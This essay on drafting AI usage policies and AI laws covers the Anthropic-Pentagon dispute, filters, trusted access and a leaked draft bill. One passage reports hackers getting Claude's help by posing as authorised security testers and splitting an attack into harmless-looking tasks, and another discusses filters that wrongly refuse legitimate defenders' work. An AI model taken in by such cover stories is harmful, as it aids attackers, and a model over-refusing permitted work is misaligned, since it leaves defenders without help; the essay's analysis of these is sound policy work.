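Usage policies usually bind customers who have little choice but to accept them. The US Department of Defense had more bargaining power. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, and the two later clashed over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

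OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and published extracts. The extracts allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording under which the department would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources.

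Mock cases show how far apart these three formulas are.

| Mock case | Anthropic's two exclusions | All lawful purposes | OpenAI's published wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts buy location data on a million Americans and have the model follow their movements. | Barred, if this is "mass surveillance" | Allowed, if the purchase and the analysis are lawful | Barred, because the tracking is deliberate |
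| Analysts studying a foreign network collect thousands of Americans' messages along the way. | Unclear | Allowed, if the collection is lawful | Arguably allowed, because the surveillance of Americans is not intentional |
| Drones choose and attack targets with nobody approving them. | Barred | Allowed, unless a law forbids it | Barred only where law or policy requires human control |
| A soldier approves fifty targets in ten seconds, and the drones attack. | Unclear. The weapon may not be "fully" autonomous. | Allowed, unless a law forbids it | Depends on what counts as human control |

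The last case is the military equivalent of an employer approving whatever the hiring software recommends, and neither company's wording clearly settles it. The third case shows a different weakness in OpenAI's clause, which refers to the department's own policy. If the department relaxes that policy, the restriction may weaken without anyone amending the contract, unless another clause ties it to the policy in force at signing.

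Anthropic's exclusions apply regardless of what the law permits, but they leave open who decides what "mass surveillance" means. If Anthropic decides, it could stop a lawful military operation because its staff interpreted the term broadly. The Pentagon's formula gives that decision to the government, whose lawyers have their own reasons to interpret the law in the government's favor.

### The supply-chain designation

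After Anthropic refused to give way to the Pentagon in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. This allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California called one "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani,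 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

The law before the California judge concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". An American supplier in a contract dispute fits the second description more easily. This may explain part of the disagreement, although the California judge was also concerned with the government's motive.

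Each side accused the other of overreach. Katsas's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a company that interprets its own usage policy and can build that interpretation into the product. The California judge thought the government had used a security power against a critic. Before the dispute, a tester could have read either supply-chain law while playing an official who wanted to punish a stubborn supplier, and asked whether a disagreement over contract terms was enough to invoke it.

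### Customers who lie and customers who can't prove the truth

Most loophole-seekers under a usage policy give the model a cover story. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had persuaded Claude to help them by posing as employees of a security firm running authorised tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

Legitimate defenders truthfully give the same explanation. When filters blocked Hugging Face's staff during their investigation in July, the blocked requests contained traces of a real attack, which is what such a filter is meant to detect.

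Companies have published some error rates for other filters. In early 2025, Anthropic found that a set of classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with weapons increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported that a newer version refused only 0.05% of traffic. These are good results, but they don't measure how often a hacking filter blocks a legitimate tester.

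A low average error rate across all traffic can also hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose a company receives a million harmless requests a day, including 2,000 from security staff, and its filter wrongly blocks 400 of theirs and 100 of everyone else's. The filter then blocks 0.05% of all harmless requests but 20% of those from security staff.

| | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | Error rate |
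|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 998,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **500** | **0.05%** |

The company could truthfully publish a rate of 0.05% while its filter blocked a fifth of the defenders' work. A tester should ask for the rate among the people most likely to need the blocked ability. The tester should also ask what share of genuine attacks the filter misses, because a filter that blocks nothing would have a rate of zero.

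### Letting trusted users through

The usual remedy is trusted access, in which a company checks who its customers are and relaxes the filters for some of them. OpenAI included such a scheme among its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons also exempts trusted users from some filters. In a non-binding 2024 plan, the company said it would judge applicants by their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use was.

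Under trusted access, the company assesses the person instead of the request, which is usually easier. But "trustworthiness" and "beneficial" are broad standards, and the company applies them itself. A reviewer who fears blame for approving the wrong person can reject an independent researcher with no famous employer. A loophole-seeker will try to join an approved organisation or steal an employee's login, so the company still has to watch what trusted users do.

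Mock cases can test a trusted-access scheme before it opens. In one pair of cases, a bank's security team and a freelancer hired by the bank might make the same request to analyse a malicious program. In another case, a hospital that has never applied for access might discover an intrusion at two in the morning. The testers should record how long each of them waits for a person to look at the case. If the hospital has to fill in a form and wait up to five working days for an answer, the scheme won't help it that night.

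## Repairing a clause without creating the opposite fault

Most of the standard ways to fix a faulty clause protect against one kind of misreader by giving the other more room, so the repaired clause needs testing again. A repair also has to address the trick itself, because SocioHack's planner often got round an automatic fix by rewording the same trick.

### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause for the licensing law might read: "This law exists to stop software from unfairly depriving people of a job, a loan or a home, and courts should read it in that light." A judge could cite it against the lender that calls its live loans "research". But an ambitious prosecutor could cite it against a website that gives interview tips, by arguing that bad tips deprive people of jobs. Adding "It creates no duties beyond those in the sections below" would reduce that risk.

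Article 1 of the AI Act lists both supporting innovation and protecting fundamental rights among its purposes, so a firm and a regulator in the same dispute could each cite a purpose that supports their side.

### Anti-avoidance rules

A general anti-avoidance rule might read: "Officials may disregard any arrangement made mainly to escape this law." It would cover tricks that no drafter foresaw, but it would also let an official treat an ordinary business decision, such as training a smaller model because it costs less, as avoidance.

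The UK's general anti-abuse rule for tax, in the Finance Act 2013, guards against overzealous enforcement. Officials must show that a tax advantage was one of an arrangement's main purposes, and that entering into the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this second test double reasonableness. The taxpayer wins if sensible people could disagree about whether the arrangement was reasonable. Officials must also ask an independent panel for its opinion, which the courts have to take into account.

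Under a similar rule for AI, the developer of model A, which stopped just below the compute threshold, would probably be safe, since many engineers would consider stopping there a sensible way to save money. A developer that published trillions of words of synthetic text only to avoid counting the compute used to generate them would have more trouble defending its choice. But the rule would be harder to apply to AI than to tax, because AI regulators have little normal practice to compare a scheme with, while tax officials have decades of it.

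Drafters can also write a narrow rule against one trick. California's revenue test leaves out a rich laboratory with no sales. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, avoids that gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer might then try to understate its spending. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, counts development spending however the company records it.

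A developer might also split a product to stay under a user threshold. The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote a model statute that sets the threshold at 25 million monthly users, averaged over a year and added up across affiliates and "substantially similar offerings". A developer couldn't avoid the statute by dividing its chatbot into two apps, though it could still argue that a coding assistant isn't substantially similar to a chatbot.

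### Recital 22 and output from abroad

To stop firms from avoiding the law by moving their computers abroad, a drafter could write, "This law applies wherever the software runs, if somebody uses its output here." The EU's AI Act words this condition in two slightly different ways. Article 2 refers to output that "is used in the Union", and recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there.

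Read alone, the article could cover a Canadian clinic whose patient takes an AI-written report to a doctor in France. The recital's intention test protects the clinic, but it also lets a loophole-seeking firm deny that it intended any European use. A better repair would put the test in the article and presume intention if the firm knew its customer was in the EU.

### Thresholds that a regulator can move

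A limited power to update a threshold might read: "The regulator may change this figure once a year, by no more than a factor of three, after publishing its evidence." A hostile official trying to cut the threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^22 would need seven annual changes. But the limit would also seriously hamper the regulator if a new training method suddenly made much smaller models dangerous.

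The European Commission can amend the AI Act's figure, but the European Parliament or the member states can block a change within three months. California takes a more cautious approach in SB 53, which requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year but leaves the decision to the legislature.

Even a regulator with full power to update a rule can be slow. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. The department took a year to drop the connection test, and Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new limits.

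### Records and added elements

Employers in New York City could decide privately that the hiring law did not apply to them. A repaired clause might read: "Anyone who decides that this law does not cover their system must record the reason and show it to the regulator on request." Article 6(4) of the AI Act places a similar duty on providers who conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. Limiting the duty to listed systems matters because otherwise any business that uses a spreadsheet might pay a lawyer to explain why the law doesn't cover it. A loophole-seeker can still copy a standard excuse, so someone has to inspect a sample of the records.

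Adding an element to a definition narrows it. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, for example, requires that access be unauthorised. The enforcer must then prove the lack of authorisation as well as the access, and an intruder may claim that a vague email gave permission.

### Safe harbours, time to cure and limits on lawsuits

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, uses three other devices that restrain the enforcer directly.

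A safe harbour might read: "A developer that carries out the regulator's published tests has taken reasonable care." This reassures careful firms, but it also protects a firm that passes the tests while knowing they miss a serious danger. The drafter could add "unless it knew of a serious risk that the tests do not cover". Texas gives a defence to companies that find their own violations through testing, including red-teaming, and to those that substantially follow the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in its June framework that complying with a federal AI law should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

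Texas also gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. A model clause would read, "The regulator may not seek a penalty if the firm fixes the problem within 60 days." This helps a firm that misunderstood the law, but it also rewards waiting. If compliance costs €20,000 and a firm has a 5% chance of receiving a notice this year, it expects to spend only €1,000 if it does nothing until notified. The drafter can limit the right to cure to a first violation that has harmed nobody. California's voters removed a guaranteed 30-day cure period from state enforcement of their privacy law, effective in 2023.

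A clause letting only the attorney general sue would have prevented the malicious lawsuits that Judge Mendez feared under California's deepfake law. But a law with that clause may go unenforced if the office has other priorities, as New York's consumer department did. The draft federal Great American AI Act would let more than one office enforce it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the US attorney general could seek penalties from developers, and state attorneys general could in certain circumstances.

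### Review and expiry dates

The same federal draft would let two of its sections on developers expire after three years. A drafter might write, "Sections 4 and 5 expire in three years unless the legislature renews them." An expiry date limits the damage from a clause that proves too broad. But it also gives developers a reason to delay and lobby, and it can leave a gap if the duties expire while a ban on state laws continues. Nor does it guarantee a serious review. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and extended some of them repeatedly before they lapsed in 2020.

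### Vagueness and lenity

American courts have two doctrines that restrain wide readings of penal laws, even when the drafter has not included any limits. One is the vagueness doctrine, which lets a court strike down a law that does not tell ordinary people what it forbids or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a residual clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had failed for years to agree on which crimes qualified.

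Under the rule of lenity, a court that can't resolve an ambiguity in a criminal law chooses the reading that favours the defendant. Holmes, who wrote about the "bad man", applied a similar idea in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). The defendant had taken a stolen aeroplane across state lines under a law that banned transporting a stolen car, truck, motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Holmes accepted that "vehicle" could include an aeroplane, but thought most people would picture something that moves on land, so the Court reversed the conviction.

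Judges turn to lenity only if serious doubt remains after they have tried the usual methods of interpretation, and they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws. The lenity and vagueness doctrines could help a developer facing prison under the Sanders-Casar bill much more than one facing a civil penalty under SB 1047, and neither helps a defendant who settles.

Lenity can also help loophole-seekers, since a firm with a plausible narrow reading of an unclear law may win. Legislators who add prison terms to make a law stronger may therefore lead judges to read it more narrowly.

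### One clause, three rounds

The licensing law from the earlier mock cases reads: "Nobody may use an AI system without a licence if it makes or substantially assists a decision about who gets a job, a loan or a home. Systems used for research need no licence." The panels disagreed mostly about "substantially assists".

In round 1, the drafters write: "Nobody may use software without a licence to score, rank or filter candidates for a job, a loan or a home if the result settles a real case or reaches somebody who helps to settle it." They use "software" so that firms can't argue about what counts as AI. They drop the research exemption because studies of old cases no longer need one.

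Under the new wording, adding a human reviewer no longer takes a firm outside the law. Yew and colleagues cite an argument that American medical device makers can sometimes avoid regulation by putting a medical professional at the end of the process. But the new wording also covers a manager's spreadsheet and misses software that describes candidates in prose.

**In round 2**, the drafters replace "score, rank or filter" with "evaluate" and add: "Software does not evaluate a candidate if a person chose every factor and its weight and the software only does the arithmetic." That fixes both faults, but two new cases reveal two more. A manager can avoid the rule by typing in weights that a machine-learning model worked out, and a landlord with one spare room needs a licence to ask a chatbot about two possible tenants.

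In round 3, they add three sentences: "A person has not chosen a weight that they took from software's analysis of past candidates. Anyone who relies on the exception for arithmetic must record who chose the weights and how. Anyone who considers fewer than 20 candidates a year, counted together with affiliates, needs no licence."

The table shows whether each user needs a licence, with wrong answers in bold.

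| Mock case | Drafters want | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lender calls its live loan scoring "research" | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter reads every CV, in the order software ranked them | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A spreadsheet adds up interview marks, using weights a manager chose | No | Unclear | **Yes** | No | No |
| A job seeker writes a CV with a free tool | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
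| Software describes each candidate in a paragraph, with no score | Yes | – | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| A model works out the weights and a manager types them into a spreadsheet | Yes | – | – | **No** | Yes |
| A landlord with a spare room asks a chatbot to compare two tenants | No | – | – | **Yes** | No |
| A letting agency splits into 40 companies with 15 candidates each | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| A manager sets a spreadsheet's weights after reading a published study of hiring | No | – | – | – | **Yes** |

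The wording still gives the wrong result in the last case because the study almost certainly used software to analyse past candidates. The drafters could limit the sentence to an employer's own candidates, but a vendor could then sell weights based on other employers' candidates. They would probably do better to keep the wording and have the regulator publish the case as an example of what the law does not cover. The regulator could withdraw the example within weeks if firms abused it.

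The exemption for small users has a drawback too, because a firm can now use a biased tool on 19 people a year. The legislators have to decide whether to accept that.

### Anthropic's draft bill meets its critics

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft would let a court halt a model for 45 days and uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Nobody had introduced the bill yet, so the leak became an unplanned adversarial review. Most of the critics were safety advocates, who looked more for weakness than for overreach.

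Critics objected most strongly to the bill's procedure for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

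Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, highlighted two phrases in the draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators, so a judge with no technical training would have to determine whether a model can help build a weapon. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

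Two mock cases, compared with the FRONTIER Act, show what is at stake. According to Rep. Trahan's office in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department itself suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination.

| Mock case | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learn on a Friday night that a model is helping people make a pathogen, and the developer disputes it. | The model stays available until a judge is persuaded. | Officials can suspend it while they complete their finding. |
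| An official with a grudge against a developer invents an emergency. | A judge can refuse before any harm is done. | The developer may lose its product first and argue later. |

Anthropic had reason to worry about the second case, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk that year. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. He compared the procedure to the law on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that officials can get a temporary order under that law without notifying the employer, and thought the comparison understated AI's dangers, some of which are irreversible.

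Better wording could reduce both risks: "The department may suspend a model for five days on a written finding. The suspension then ends unless a court extends it, after weighing the harm of an order against the harm of having none. The department may not suspend the model again on the same facts." In its June framework, Anthropic had suggested provisional measures that would lapse if a court did not uphold them.

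### The wording on state laws

The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim reports that it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make court orders against a model harder to get than they are now.

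Cimino said the draft favoured the states wherever it was ambiguous, but admitted that this language was "not precise enough". He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model, but offered no replacement text. He noted that Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds from California law, and said it was probably time to reconsider them.

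Comparing the draft with Anthropic's June framework could have revealed part of the problem before the leak. In the framework, Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only in return for federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. It also wanted published standards for evaluators and warned that companies might shop for lenient evaluators. The draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. In defence, Cimino said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted.

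On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the wording on state laws was too broad and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

### Precise words now or a court's answer later

Drafters can avoid an argument over state laws by using a broad term and leaving its meaning to judges. For example, proposals to override state AI laws often exempt "generally applicable" ones. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no cases that did much to clarify what the term would mean for AI, and expected the question to take years to settle. Until then, a state could not know which of its laws had survived. The scope of an override can also outweigh the rest of a bill. In *Congress Should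 Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written.

Kaplow's 1992 article offers a way to choose between a precise rule and a standard. A precise rule takes more work to write, but the work is worthwhile if the same situation will come up often, because otherwise thousands of people each have to pay for advice. A standard takes less work for rare and varied situations, since most of the cases a drafter could prepare for will never happen. By that reasoning, the licensing law should define precisely who needs a licence, because every employer and lender will ask. It can leave contrived schemes to a standard like the UK's double reasonableness test.

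Choosing between a precise definition and a vague one is harder for AI, because the precise one may become outdated before a court has interpreted the vague one. Drafters can get some of the benefits of both by putting mock cases in the law. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 attached short invented cases to many of its sections to show how they applied. A licensing law could do the same with the recruiter and the spreadsheet, and say that the examples are not a complete list. A loophole-seeker would still try to make its software look like the spreadsheet, but would have to explain to a judge why the software wasn't more like the recruiter's.
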